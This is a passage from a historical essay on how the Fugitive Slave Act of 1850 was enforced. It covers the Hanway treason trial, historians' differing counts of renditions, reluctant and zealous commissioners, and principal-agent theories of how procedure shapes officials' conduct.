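Section 7 was much harsher than the 1793 Act, which let a claimant sue an obstructor for $500 but did not let the government imprison the obstructor. Section 7 also protected claimants who seized someone without a warrant, whereas the general federal obstruction law protected officers carrying out court orders.

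Peleg Sprague, the Boston district judge, set out both laws in March 1851, after a crowd rescued Shadrach Minkins from the federal courtroom. His *Charge to Grand Jury* listed the acts for which jurors might indict someone, starting with treason and ending with the offences in section 7, but did not include refusing to join a posse.

Under the common law, the rules that judges had developed without statutes, refusing a sheriff's summons to help was an offence. But the Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal courts could not punish common-law crimes. A federal prosecutor would therefore have needed a statute that punished refusal, and section 5 commanded people to help without setting a penalty for refusing. A state might have prosecuted the refusal under its own law, but few northern states were likely to try.

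Sprague also told the jurors that conscience did not excuse resistance. He asked them to imagine a ship arriving with sick passengers. Some citizens sincerely believe the disease is contagious and want to keep the passengers aboard, while others sincerely believe it is not and think keeping them there is cruel. The two groups cannot both have their way, he argued, so society has to decide through its regular institutions, and everyone has a duty to submit.

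Sprague's argument is a good one against rescuing a prisoner by force, because a rescuer replaces society's decision with his own. It is a much weaker argument for joining a posse, because someone who stands aside leaves the decision in place and only declines to carry it out himself. Sprague spoke of submission and did not claim that his reasoning required anyone to help.

### The trial of Castner Hanway

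The government came close to treating a refusal to help as a capital crime after a fight near Christiana, Pennsylvania, on 11 September 1851. Edward Gorsuch of Maryland had obtained warrants in Philadelphia for several people who had escaped from him. At about daybreak he, his son, an officer named Henry Kline and four other men reached the house of a man named Parker. Armed Black residents upstairs refused to surrender, and one fired at Gorsuch. Kline then fired a pistol to frighten them.

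As more armed Black neighbours gathered outside, Castner Hanway and another white man arrived. Kline showed them his warrants and demanded their help, but they refused, and he gave up the attempt. The crowd, by then about a hundred people, attacked Gorsuch's party, killing Gorsuch and wounding his son.

A grand jury indicted Hanway and others for treason, which carried the death penalty. The Constitution limits treason to "levying war" against the United States or helping its enemies. But on 29 September, in his *Charge to Grand Jury* for the federal circuit court in Philadelphia, Judge John Kane had said that levying war could include joining with others to oppose a public statute by force.

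Justice Robert Grier and Judge Kane presided over Hanway's trial. Grier's charge to the jury, printed in the report of *United States v. Hanway* (1851), was openly hostile to abolitionists. He called the killing a "murderous tragedy" and blamed it partly on people who had preached against the Act. But his instructions on the law helped Hanway in two ways.

Grier first distinguished refusing to help from taking part. If Hanway had stood aside because he feared injury or had scruples about catching fugitives, he had perhaps failed in a citizen's duty. Grier said the law might fine and imprison him for "such neutrality", but that it did not make him guilty of the riot, murder or treason that others had committed.

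Grier then told the jury that the fight was not treason. Treason required a plan to defeat a law generally, and he saw no evidence of one. Smugglers who fought revenue officers committed serious crimes, he explained, but for private gain and not to overthrow the revenue laws. Similarly, the people at Christiana had gathered to protect one another from men they considered kidnappers. Grier saw no evidence that they knew of the Acts the government accused them of resisting.

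The jury acquitted Hanway. The prosecutor, J. W. Ashmead, then said he would drop four lesser charges because Hanway had already been through an ordeal, so no jury decided whether his refusal to help was itself a crime. Grier clearly thought it could be a misdemeanour, but in this passage he cited no statute that made it one. The best reading is that bystanders had a legal duty to help, but that federal courts had no clear power to punish them for refusing.

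Refusing was still risky, because Grier also said that jurors could consider a refusal along with other evidence that a man had conspired with the rioters. A bystander who declined to help an officer might reasonably have worried that a prosecutor would use it against him, especially after Hanway had faced the death penalty at trial.

The government also had soldiers and marines, who could not easily refuse to help. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing advised that a marshal could include them in his posse, and federal troops helped take Anthony Burns to his ship in Boston that June. But the government did not always send men. In October the people of Worcester, Massachusetts, drove out a federal officer who had come to arrest an abolitionist. Benjamin Hallett, by then the federal district attorney, asked Washington for more men, but none came.

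### What juries did with section 7

The Act kept juries out of the hearings that decided whether a fugitive was returned, but the Constitution guaranteed a jury to anyone the government prosecuted under section 7 for helping a fugitive. Northern jurors therefore had a say in whether those defendants were punished.

Wingert counts roughly eleven convictions of abolitionists during the decade. Most of those convicted spent ten to thirty days in jail, far below the six-month maximum. Courts often reduced the fines, or supporters paid them. In December 1854 an Indiana jury agreed to convict Benjamin Waterhouse only if the court cancelled his $50 fine and sentenced him to one hour, which he could serve in the courtroom. William Connelly, a newspaperman who had helped two people from Kentucky, served twenty days in 1858, and supporters then paraded him through Cincinnati.

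Sherman Booth, who helped rescue Joshua Glover from a Milwaukee jail in 1854, was sentenced to one month but spent ten months in jail because he did not pay the court costs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declared the Act unconstitutional, but the United States Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), and federal officers rearrested Booth in March 1860. Supporters freed him that summer, and he spoke at a campaign rally for Abraham Lincoln before officers caught him again in October.

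George Gordon, president of Iberia College in Ohio, may have received the harshest punishment. In November 1861, after the war had begun, a court sentenced him to six months in jail and a $300 fine for his part in a rescue the year before. Lincoln pardoned him in April 1862.

Eleven convictions probably deterred few committed activists. That number may understate the law's effect on everyone else, because a person deciding whether to hide a fugitive also had to consider legal bills and a possible $1,000 payment to the claimant. Section 7 set severe maximum penalties, but prosecutors had to persuade juries to convict, and many prosecutors dropped charges or settled for light sentences.

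### Charges against federal officers

Marshals who obeyed section 5 could face legal trouble from a state. Vigilance committees used personal liberty laws and ordinary criminal law to bring officers before state courts. In Syracuse, New York, the state tried deputy marshal Henry Allen for kidnapping in 1852.

John Freeman, whom William Sullivan had released in Indianapolis, sued the federal marshal there in 1853 for physically abusing him. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in Freeman's favour in 1855, but the case was dismissed because he had filed it in the wrong county. After Freeman sued, President Franklin Pierce's administration promised to defend any officer "harassed with suits" for returning fugitives.

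Deputy marshals who had legal help could still be arrested repeatedly. In September 1853 activists charged three deputies with assaulting William Thomas, who had fought them off and escaped in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania. Over the next nine months the deputies kept winning their release, and state officials arrested them three more times. Kane complained that if this continued, it would be hard to ensure that officers did their duty faithfully.

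Commissioners and claimants faced charges too. A kidnapping prosecution of Commissioner John Moore in Indiana ended without a trial in September 1855 but left him "out of pocket a considerable sum". At least eighteen claimants had to answer charges in northern courts. Most won dismissals, though a Buffalo court fined Benjamin Rust of Kentucky $50 for assaulting a fugitive named Daniel Davis.

A certificate of removal shielded the claimant, so it gave officers little obvious protection from all this. In February 1855 Senator Isaac Toucey of Connecticut introduced a bill to move cases against federal officers into federal courts. It passed the Senate, but the House never voted on it.

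A marshal therefore risked a $1,000 fine if he refused a warrant and a state prosecution if he carried it out. The federal penalty was larger and more certain as written, but fighting the state charge could take time and money even if he won.

In May 1857, this conflict led local officials in Ohio to arrest a federal posse. The posse had returned to Mechanicsburg to arrest residents who had helped Addison White avoid capture. The federal district attorney warned Washington that without a show of force, it would become "wholly impossible to execute any process in Ohio" connected with the Act. President James Buchanan and Governor Salmon Chase then agreed to a settlement. The officers went free, and the rescuers faced no criminal charges but agreed to pay the slaveholder for White. Pratt had wanted similar compensation to come from the Treasury.

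## How the commissioners behaved, 1850 to 1860

A marshal who refused a warrant owed the claimant $1,000, but a commissioner could turn a claimant away without penalty, and the Act set no time limit for a summary hearing. Commissioners therefore had some discretion over whether to act and how fast, as well as over what to decide. The main evidence of how they used it comes from three historians who counted cases under the Act. They disagree about how many cases there were and at first appear to disagree about how those cases ended.

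### Three counts of the cases

Stanley Campbell's *The Slave Catchers* lists 332 people seized as fugitive slaves, whom he found in microfilmed newspapers and abolitionist pamphlets. Federal officials heard the cases of 191 of them and sent 157, or 82 percent, back to slavery. Slaveholders took back the other 141 people on the list without a federal hearing.

Later writers often did not distinguish between these groups. In *Resistance Lawyering*, Farbman (2019) quotes the Civil War historian James McPherson as writing that 332 fugitives "were returned and only eleven declared free". Officials did release eleven of the 332, but another 23 escaped or were rescued, so 298 were returned. If none of those 23 had already lost a ruling, claimants won 157 of 168 decided cases, or 93 percent.

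Farbman made his own list by checking earlier ones against newspapers and court reports. He counts 210 cases, up to 1863, in which somebody had begun the Act's process, usually by getting a warrant. Only 159 of these reached a full hearing before a commissioner who ruled or was ready to rule. Unlike Campbell, Farbman also looked at where each person ended up. Officials released 22 people, 42 escaped or were rescued, and supporters bought the freedom of 17 soon after a commissioner had ruled against them. In all, 81 people ended up free, nearly four in ten. Campbell counts James Hamlet, one of the 17, as a remand.

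Wingert had access to many more digitized newspapers. He searched them for slaveholders' surnames, which let him tell when two reports with different details described the same case, and he found that Campbell had counted some cases twice. Campbell had also mistaken some state and local hearings for federal ones, and some kidnappings for official renditions. Wingert thinks Farbman also counted several cases twice, and he objects to Farbman including warrants that never led to an arrest.

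| | Campbell | Farbman | Wingert |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the count | Those who came before a federal official | Those against whom a claimant had begun the process | Those whom federal authorities arrested |
| Period | 1850 to 1860 | 1850 to 1863 | September 1850 to December 1860 |
| Total | 191 | 210 | 135 |
| Main result | 157 sent back (82%) | 81 ended up free (39%) | 107 sent back (79%) |

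All three counted people, and one hearing could cover several. Pinsker found only about 125 hearings before commissioners in Campbell's appendix.

The results conflict less than the table suggests. If the 17 people whose supporters bought their freedom count as remands, at most 146 of Farbman's 210 lost their cases. Excluding the 42 who got away, that is at most 146 of 168, or 87 percent. Farbman's count looks more hopeful because he includes what happened outside the hearing room. He agrees that the Act was as harsh inside it as historians have always thought.

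### Claims that never reached a hearing

All three lists leave out slaveholders who stayed at home, and most of those who went north but could not find a willing official. Both groups were probably large. Wingert cites estimates that between 1,000 and 3,000 people escaped each year, or 10,000 to 30,000 over the decade. His 107 renditions are about 1 percent of the lower figure and 0.4 percent of the higher one. Pinsker notes that the records of vigilance committees in New York, Boston and Philadelphia together document more than 1,250 successful escapes. He thinks that someone who reached free soil was at least ten times more likely to stay free than to be caught.

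The fee's effect was hard to judge partly because claimants chose which cases to bring. Officials also chose which cases to hear, so the remand rate, which counts only cases heard, can hide many refusals. Suppose 100 slaveholders travel north with equally good claims. Sixty find no commissioner willing to hear their cases, and the other 40 obtain 32 certificates. The remand rate is 80 percent, although only 32 of the 100 slaveholders succeeded. If every commissioner had been willing, 80 would have succeeded, and the remand rate would have been the same.

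There could also be an error in the other direction. Farbman notes that most commissioners kept no formal records, so a quick hearing with no lawyer or reporter present could have left no trace, and nearly all such hearings would have ended in removal. There can't have been very many, though, because the antislavery press looked hard for cases and the southern press was glad to report removals.

### Commissioners who would not act

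Most of the commissioners in office in September 1850 had taken the job in the 1840s, when it had nothing to do with slavery. Some resigned when the Act gave them the duty of handling fugitive slave cases. Charles Sumner stayed in office in Boston and ignored the new duty. Samuel Carpenter of Cincinnati announced in 1854 that the Act was unconstitutional and that he would remain a commissioner but issue no warrants for fugitives.

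Others avoided claimants without taking a stand. In September 1850 Thomas Chester of Tennessee went to Detroit and asked Commissioner Samuel Watson for help. Watson first said he had "private engagements". He then admitted that the public opposed the law and that issuing a warrant would lose him money and damage his reputation. Chester went home to Nashville and advised other slaveholders to seize people themselves. That November a Kentucky slaveholder searched Brown County, Ohio, for hours without finding a commissioner or a deputy marshal. He then travelled more than fifty miles to Cincinnati, where the commissioner he found doubted his own authority.

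Some commissioners avoided these cases. When two Kentuckians came to Phineas Wilcox's office in Columbus, Ohio, in May 1854, he told them to seize the people they wanted "without process", locked the door and galloped out of town on his horse. He resigned when he came back, and later said he had gone to look at some land. The following year, Dennis Bowen of Buffalo refused to help a group of Virginians prepare their papers. In 1859, a Maryland slave catcher called on Thomas Biddle in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and learned that Biddle was no longer a commissioner.

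These men had different reasons. Carpenter objected on constitutional grounds, and Watson was worried about his livelihood. Henry Asbury of Quincy, Illinois, resigned in October 1853 to run for county judge, hoping to calm the "unkind feelings" that his powers under the Act had caused among his neighbours. He had been the only commissioner enforcing the Act in southern Illinois, so his resignation affected claimants across the region.

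Replacing such men was difficult. In the months after the Act passed, the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania named only six new commissioners, while several existing ones resigned. Officials in the southern district of New York gave up looking and, in October 1850, ordered the clerks of the federal courts to "act as commissioners". Wingert doubts that order was legal. The new commissioners were mostly Democrats in their thirties who hoped the post would lead to a political career, which made them unusually sensitive to local opinion. Some state constitutions barred them from holding state office while they were commissioners.

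Only about forty commissioners handled a fugitive case in the whole decade. Many of the others worked far from the border and may never have been asked by a claimant, so it does not follow that they all refused. The known refusals come from a few stories, several of them told by angry slaveholders or by southern newspapers that wanted to show northern bad faith. But the stories are specific, and Watson and Wilcox had little reason to invite such publicity. There were almost certainly other refusals, since a refusal left no hearing to record.

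### Four commissioners and half the renditions

According to Wingert, four commissioners accounted for half of all renditions. He doesn't list the four together, but his figures suggest who they were. Richard McAllister of Harrisburg sent back fifteen people and Edward Ingraham of Philadelphia twelve. In Cincinnati, Edward Newhall sent back eleven people between 1855 and 1860, and John Pendery seven. Together they returned 45 people, or 42 percent of the 107. Adding the nine people whom Pendery returned in a single decision in 1854 brings the total to 54, almost exactly half.

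About 36 commissioners and a few judges ordered the other 53 renditions, so a typical commissioner who heard fugitive cases sent back one or two people in ten years.

The Act helped produce this concentration by letting claimants choose their official. One willing commissioner could serve a wide area, so claimants had little reason to use a reluctant one. Slaveholders who traced someone to Chicago often avoided the commissioner there, Philip Hoyne, and got their warrants from Stephen Corneau in Springfield. Corneau was a Republican and a neighbour of Abraham Lincoln, but he was conservative and would issue them.

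McAllister was the best known of the willing commissioners. He was a lawyer and proslavery Democrat who worked less than sixty miles from the Maryland border. Between 1850 and 1852 he built a force of borough constables and slave catchers, described himself to Maryland's governor as "a friend of Southern rights", and boasted to federal officials that he had sent back more people than any other commissioner. Onlookers at the Harrisburg railway station remembered one of these people, Abby Franklin, a mother of two, waiting in manacles for the train that would take her and her husband back to slavery without their infant child.

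McAllister's success soon caused him trouble. Section 9 made the Treasury pay when an officer escorted a prisoner south, and federal auditors began to question his expense claims. One trip to Maryland cost more than $233, while taking Hamlet all the way from New York to Baltimore had cost $152.50. His neighbours turned against him too. He lost his seat on his church's vestry, and voters rejected his chief deputies when they ran for constable. His law practice went bankrupt, and Black activists nearly burned down his house.

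McAllister hoped Franklin Pierce, who became president in March 1853, would reward him with a federal job. Pierce ignored his requests, and McAllister resigned. That July he complained in a letter that the Democratic party had failed to "indemnify me for my loss" or to reward services nobody else in the state would perform. The administration eventually gave him a post in the Kansas Territory. Pinsker writes that slave hunting in Harrisburg never recovered after McAllister left.

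Ingraham seems to have suffered less socially. Wingert, in the research journal *1850 Fugitive Slave Law*, describes him as a bookish man in his late fifties who owned a 1623 Shakespeare folio and pasted newspaper articles about the post office into a scrapbook. Several of his deputies belonged to the same volunteer fire company in the Southwark district. One of them, William Byerly, was its president and ran the boarding house where another lived. Ingraham could thus call on a group of strong men who knew one another and wanted the money. He died in November 1854.

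With both men gone, enforcement moved west. Commissioners and judges sent 38 people south between 1855 and 1860. Four Cincinnati commissioners sent 22 of them, which Wingert rounds up to 60 percent. Newhall was born in South Carolina, and his deputies used brutal methods to make arrests. New England had no official renditions after Anthony Burns's in 1854.

Geography explains some of this pattern, since Cincinnati lies across the Ohio River from Kentucky and would have had many claims whoever held the office. But proximity to Maryland can't explain why claimants largely lost Harrisburg as a place to bring cases after McAllister resigned. There, at least, the man who held the office made a large difference.

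### What lawyers did with the hearings

At least two-thirds of the people in Wingert's count had a lawyer. Vigilance committees watched the federal offices day and night and sent for antislavery lawyers when they saw anything unusual. The lawyers challenged the claimant's papers and asked for more time. Black witnesses testified in at least a tenth of the hearings. Even Ingraham tolerated most of this, though he complained to the governor of Missouri that he had been "much embarrassed, and Claimants much delayed".

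Lawyers mainly gained time, which they could use in several ways. In the autumn of 1853 a federal marshal brought a man named Lewis to Cincinnati on behalf of Alexander Marshall of Kentucky. Carpenter, who had not yet announced that he would issue no more warrants, conducted the hearing. Lewis's lawyers, John Jolliffe and the future president Rutherford Hayes, argued that Lewis was free under Ohio law and had never escaped, because Marshall had once allowed him to enter the state. The argument had failed in earlier cases, but Carpenter listened to it for several days.

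By the time Carpenter was ready to rule, a crowd had filled the courtroom. He read his review of the evidence slowly and quietly, so everybody leaned forward to hear. Lewis moved his chair back a little, saw that nobody had noticed, and moved it again until he was behind the marshal. He stood up, someone put a hat on his head, and he walked out. He reached Canada a few weeks later. Both lawyers denied planning the escape, and Farbman finds no evidence that they did. But Lewis would not have had this chance if his hearing had been as short as Hamlet's.

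The same discretion over timing could hurt an alleged fugitive. In April 1852 a New York police officer arrested Horace Preston on a false charge of theft and held him until the claimant's lawyer, Richard Busteed, was ready. Preston's lawyers did not find him until Busteed had begun calling witnesses. They persuaded the commissioner, George Morton, to adjourn overnight, and the next day they asked him to dismiss the case because nobody had produced a bill of sale. Morton took the papers home to consider that request. When he returned on Saturday morning, he ruled on the whole case and signed the certificate, although the defence witnesses were waiting in the courtroom to testify. Supporters raised $1,500 to buy Preston's freedom, and he came home about a month later.

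Delay sometimes helped win the ruling itself, even from Pendery, a commissioner who usually favoured claimants. In March 1855 a doctor was taking Rosetta Armstead from Kentucky to Virginia when ice on the Ohio River forced him to travel through Ohio by train. Activists in Columbus took her before a state judge, who declared her free because the doctor, as her owner's agent, had brought her into the state. The owner, a minister named Henry Denison, then got a warrant from Pendery. Before Pendery could hear the case, a second state judge ordered the federal marshal to release Armstead, held him in contempt when he refused, and did so again after he rearrested her. Pendery scolded her lawyers for trying to obstruct the Act, but he let them argue at length and then ruled that she was free.

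Farbman suspects that Pendery wanted to avoid a riot, and he may have, but Armstead also had a strong legal case. The Act covered people who had escaped into another state, but Denison's agent had brought her to Ohio.

The overall effect of having a lawyer is hard to measure. Farbman reports that 47.7 percent of people with lawyers ended up free, compared with 23.3 percent of those without. The second figure is probably a slip, because his own breakdown shows 23.3 percent of unrepresented people escaping and another 5.8 percent either winning release or having supporters buy their freedom, for a total of 29.1 percent. The gap is still large, and it comes entirely from releases and purchases, which freed 30.8 percent of the people who had lawyers.

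This does not prove that the lawyers caused the difference. They usually appeared where activists were well organized, and the same activists found witnesses, filled the courtroom and collected money. A claimant who got through a hearing in an hour faced none of these obstacles. Lawyers probably helped a good deal, because adjournments gave everyone else time to act, but the figures do not show how much of the difference was due to the lawyers rather than the activists.

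### John Freeman's nine weeks

The Act set no timetable for hearings, and William Sullivan, the commissioner in Indianapolis, used that freedom more generously than any other commissioner. In June 1853 Pleasant Ellington of Missouri claimed that John Freeman was a man named Sam who had escaped from him in 1836. Ellington had brought a lawyer and had reason to expect a quick hearing.

Black activists and antislavery lawyers pushed their way into the hearing room, and Sullivan let them take part. When they asked for more time to prepare, he adjourned the case for nine weeks over Ellington's furious objections.

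Ellington could do very little about Sullivan's adjournment, because the Act set no deadline and provided no appeal. Congress had left out appeals to protect certificates from other courts, but the omission also protected the adjournment.

Time mattered especially with a claim this old, because a witness would have had to recognise someone after seventeen years. In a similar case in Philadelphia in February 1851, William Purnell of Maryland claimed that Tamor Williams, a mother of six, had escaped from him in 1828. Ingraham began the case, but Judge John Kane took it over on a writ of habeas corpus, which could still be effective before a commissioner had signed a certificate. Purnell's only witness, Robert Bowen, had last seen Williams more than twenty years earlier. During two days of delay, her lawyers found four Black residents who swore that she had lived in the area since before the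 supposed escape, and Kane released her.

Sullivan eventually released Freeman too. Freeman stayed in federal custody during the delay and later sued the marshal for physically abusing him. Even so, nine weeks in custody with a chance to answer the claim was far better than being sent to Missouri within hours.

### What it cost to win

Long hearings also made claims expensive. Recovering John Weston took days of legal proceedings and cost $750, and Moses Horner's claimant reportedly spent more than $1,100. The Virginia slaveholder who paid $1,450 to recover two people in Harrisburg sold them for only $50 more than that.

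There are no sale prices for Weston or Horner, but the sums supporters paid to free other people give a rough comparison. They paid $800 for Hamlet and $1,500 for Preston, but only $350 for Stephen Bennett, whom Kane had ordered back to Maryland in January 1851. These were negotiated ransoms, so a slave trader might have paid different amounts.

The Harrisburg figures show why a slaveholder might have decided not to bring a claim. The Harrisburg slaveholder spent $725 for each person and received $750, but someone planning the same journey could not be sure of winning and would have to pay most of the costs even if he lost. With a 79 percent chance of success, the expected return was 0.79 × $750, or about $593, some $130 less than the cost. At that rate, a $725 claim was worth bringing only if the person would sell for more than about $920.

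Southern politicians had an interest in exaggerating these costs, and the Harrisburg figures come from a Senate debate in February 1851 in which Mason was complaining about the Act. Some slaveholders had motives besides money. In 1856 Margaret Garner killed her daughter in Cincinnati to keep her from slavery. The man who claimed Garner refused every offer to buy the family because, according to Farbman, he wanted to make an example of her.

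But the complaint was reasonable. Senator Solon Borland of Arkansas asked what southern man would pursue a fugitive if he had to expect delay, expense and danger. He pointed out that many fugitives lived in the free states and that few slaveholders had gone after them. If a commissioner allowed a week of argument before granting a certificate, the case counts as a success for the Act in Campbell's figures, but the delay gave the next slaveholder a reason not to pursue a fugitive.

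### Faithful enforcement or reluctant officials

Campbell concluded from the high remand rate that commissioners had "persistently" enforced the Act and that federal officers would do almost anything to help slaveholders. He thought resistance was limited to occasional outbursts. Wingert argues that most commissioners cared more about their neighbours' opinion than about the Act's harsh provisions, and that a few eager enforcers have distorted historians' view of the rest.

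Campbell was right that a claimant who reached a hearing usually won. This holds in all three counts, despite the large differences between them. Only 22 people in Farbman's list won their freedom through a ruling. Lawyers and crowds could slow a commissioner down but seldom changed his decision, and a person brought before McAllister or Newhall was in great danger.

The remand rate cannot support the rest of Campbell's conclusion. It leaves out Watson, Wilcox and Bowen, because their refusals produced no hearings. Hamlet's few hours and Preston's three days count as the same result. The rate also cannot show how many of the people sent south had really escaped from the claimant, since the Act excluded much of the evidence that might have settled the question.

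Wingert's account fits more of the evidence, particularly the small number of commissioners who heard cases and Harrisburg's decline after McAllister left. It is weakest on the many commissioners about whom almost nothing is known. Some were surely reluctant, but others may have had no claimants. "Reluctant" also describes behaviour better than belief. Watson feared for his income and Asbury wanted votes, and either might have enforced the Act in a town that approved of it.

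By the end of the decade, politicians on both sides thought the Act worked badly. Salmon Chase, the antislavery governor of Ohio, told Lincoln in 1859 that it was "almost absolutely useless as a practical measure of reclamation". Senator Robert Toombs of Georgia acknowledged in 1860 that the federal government had never been truer to its obligations than in the previous seven years. He complained instead about the northern states and their people, on whom federal officers still depended.

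Wingert's research journal describes postwar accounts in which admirers praised former commissioners as honourable men whose private feelings had nothing to do with their decisions, because the statute had left them no choice. The statute did forbid commissioners to hear an alleged fugitive's testimony or to question a section 10 record, but it did not require McAllister to build up a force of slave catchers or prevent Sullivan from waiting nine weeks.

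## How procedure shapes what officials do

William Sullivan and Richard McAllister held the same office under the same statute and used it in nearly opposite ways. Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem. It arises when a principal relies on an agent for work that burdens the agent, and the principal cannot easily check how well the agent has done it. In 1850 the principal was the majority in Congress that passed the Act, and the agents were the commissioners, marshals and deputies scattered across the free states.

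### Rules set in advance

An employer usually gets workers to follow instructions by tying pay to results and inspecting the work. Congress can hold hearings and review budgets, but this takes up politicians' time. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), discuss a less time-consuming method called a "fire alarm", in which the people who should benefit from a law report officials who ignore it. Slaveholders readily complained about such officials. The men who failed to capture the Crafts wrote to Georgia newspapers, and Mason denounced evasive officials in the Senate.

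An alarm is useful only if Congress can then correct the official, which is harder than it sounds. A simplified version of the three scholars' model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly officials enforce a law. The House prefers 3 and the Senate prefers 8. Each wants a result as close as possible to its preference, and both must agree to any change. Enforcement starts at 0, and the two chambers agree to raise it to 5.

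Officials then enforce the law at 4. The Senate wants to restore 5, but the House prefers 4 to 5 and refuses. If enforcement instead falls to 2, both chambers want something stricter, but the House will accept nothing above 4, because its preferred level is 3 and 4 is as far from that as 2 is. Either way, the Senate cannot restore the original bargain, even though nobody in Congress has changed their preferences.

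In 1851 Mason wanted the president to dismiss commissioners who evaded the Fugitive Slave Act, and in 1855 the Senate passed Toucey's bill to protect federal officers from state courts. Neither proposal became law. Northerners held most of the seats in the House, and many of them did not want to make the Act work better.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that a legislature does better to constrain officials before they act. It can write the result into the statute if it knows exactly what it wants, or, if the right result depends on facts it does not yet have, it can decide who takes part, what evidence counts and who has the burden of proof. They had already argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that such rules let politicians guide an agency without monitoring it. Congress could not name every person who had escaped from slavery in the statute,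 so it had to rely on procedure.

They call using procedure to favour chosen groups "stacking the deck". They also expect an agency's procedures to reproduce the political balance at the time Congress passed the law, so that every group active in the debate keeps some protection. The Act plainly stacked the deck, but it did not reproduce that balance. Seventy-five representatives voted against it, yet almost nothing in its procedures protected the people they had tried to defend.

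The theory also predicts that an agency will run on "autopilot", with its decisions following the favoured group's wishes without new legislation. This is partly right, since claimants started every case and enforcement therefore depended on how many of them came north. According to the theory, politicians will not mind if a favoured group stops using its advantages. But southern senators minded very much, because slaveholders still wanted people returned and were giving up only because of the cost and delay.

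The Act also departed from the theory on speed. Congress often requires agencies to give public notice and hold hearings, which slows them down and gives politicians time to step in before a policy changes. Delay preserves the existing situation, which for a regulatory agency is usually the policy Congress enacted. In a fugitive case, the existing situation was a person living free in Boston or Philadelphia, so the drafters wanted a summary hearing.

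### A promise slaveholders could believe

Basinger (2003), in *Regulating Slavery*, applied the theory of deck-stacking to the Act. He argues that Congress arranged both the offices and the hearings to favour slaveholders in order to make the Constitution's old promise to return fugitives credible. A promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect it to be kept even after it becomes inconvenient. Basinger writes that this one had gone unenforced for more than half a century. That is too strong for the early years, because Hummel and Weingast (2006), in *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, write that the free states cooperated willingly at first.

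Hummel and Weingast explain why slaveholders wanted reassurance in 1850. The slave states had long held half the seats in the Senate, which let them block hostile laws. Admitting California would end that balance, and no slave territory was ready to join the Union to restore it. Northern Democrats could promise to admit a slave state later, but one Congress cannot bind the next. Many of them had also voted for the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, so southerners had reason to doubt the promise.

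In Hummel and Weingast's account, the vote on the fugitive bill was a test of northern Democrats. Many northern voters hated the measure, so a northern Democrat who supported it showed that he would accept political damage to keep his southern allies. Basinger places more weight on the procedures, which would continue to favour claimants without another vote. Both explanations could be true. If Hummel and Weingast are right, an offensive clause such as the unequal fee was useful to southerners even if it changed few rulings, because it made voting for the bill more politically damaging for northerners. There is no direct evidence that the drafters kept the fee for that reason.

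*The Courts and Slavery in the United States* applies the idea of credible commitment to judges, arguing that the federal courts tried to strengthen the national commitment to slavery and offset northern resistance. *Ableman v. Booth* is an example.

To test his argument, Basinger analysed how members of Congress voted on the final bill and its amendments. Three things affected how likely a member was to take the antislavery position: whether he came from a free or a slave state, whether he was a Whig or a Democrat, and how much support the Free Soil party, which opposed the spread of slavery into the territories, had. In Hummel and Weingast's tally, every southerner who voted supported the bill, while only one in five free-state members did, but free-state Democrats favoured it 27 to 16.

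These figures leave out the members who avoided the vote. Hummel and Weingast count 39 northern representatives, many of whom waited in the corridors. The bill passed the House 109 to 75, so it would have failed if all 39 had voted no. Some presumably wanted it to pass without publicly supporting it. Their absence would have done little to reassure southerners who needed allies willing to be seen voting with them.

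Basinger also found that political conflict was sharper over amendments about procedure, such as evidence and burdens of proof, than over amendments about structure, meaning who holds authority and resources. This supports his view that members understood how much the rules of a hearing could affect its result. But voters knew and cared about the right to a jury as a principle, so some members may have fought over procedure mainly to be seen doing so.

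Congress may have paid too little attention to structure. Basinger describes the commissioners as a new bureaucracy, but most of those serving in 1850 had taken the job before it involved slavery, and Congress left new appointments to the circuit courts. Congress therefore had little control over who the commissioners were, which mattered a great deal because four of them accounted for half the renditions.

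### Narrow rules and biased rules

The Act's main devices worked in six ways, and all six favoured claimants. Only some of them reduced an official's discretion.

| What the device did | Main example | Effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a question | A section 10 record settled escape and service owed | Left the commissioner only the question of identity |
| Removed information | The alleged fugitive could not testify | Left the commissioner free to rule either way, but with less to go on |
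| Tilted the payoff | Ten dollars for a certificate, five for a refusal | Left both rulings open |
| Put a price on refusal | A marshal who refused a warrant owed $1,000 | Took away the marshal's choice of whether to act |
| Prevented correction | No court could disturb a certificate | Took power from other courts and made the commissioner's ruling final |
| Let the claimant choose who decided | Judges and commissioners had equal authority over a claim | Left each official's choices unchanged |

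Narrowing officials' discretion is different from biasing it. Suppose ten commissioners heard the same claim, and five would grant a certificate while five would refuse. A rule that narrowed their discretion would make them more likely to agree with one another, whichever way they ruled. A rule could instead bias them toward granting certificates and still leave them divided, perhaps eight to two in favor.

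A strict rule can still treat both sides equally. The usual ban on testimony by the parties to a civil suit left the judge no choice about whom to hear, but it applied to both parties. The Act barred only the alleged fugitive from testifying.

A rule can also leave an official plenty of discretion and still be biased. Section 8, as printed in *The Fugitives from Justice Act, 1850*, set the lower fee for cases in which the proof did not justify a certificate "in the opinion of such commissioner". It left the decision to the commissioner's judgment but paid him less if he released someone. The 1793 Act, which House Divided describes as setting up a "barebones process", also left the official to judge the proof, but it did not pay him more for finding it satisfactory.

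According to *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered*, George Ticknor Curtis ruled in the Sims case that the fee was permissible because nobody had to accept the higher amount. A commissioner could indeed turn down the extra five dollars, but the statute offered it for only one of the two possible rulings.

The difference between narrowing and biasing affects which reforms would have helped. Giving McAllister more discretion would not have helped the people he arrested, since he already used his discretion to help claimants. But if Congress had made a commissioner's refusal as final as a certificate, a claimant who lost could not have tried again before another official. That would have made the Act fairer while reducing later officials' discretion.

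### Officials who had their own reasons

Other scholars think formal rules have less influence on what officials do. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and others who deal with the public directly. They have too many cases and too little time, and their supervisors cannot watch them closely. They develop routines to cope, and these become the policy the public actually experiences.

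In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), a study of American public employees, John Brehm and Scott Gates found that employees' own preferences, and those of their colleagues, explained their work better than supervisors' rewards and punishments did. If so, whom an agency hires matters more than its ability to discipline them.

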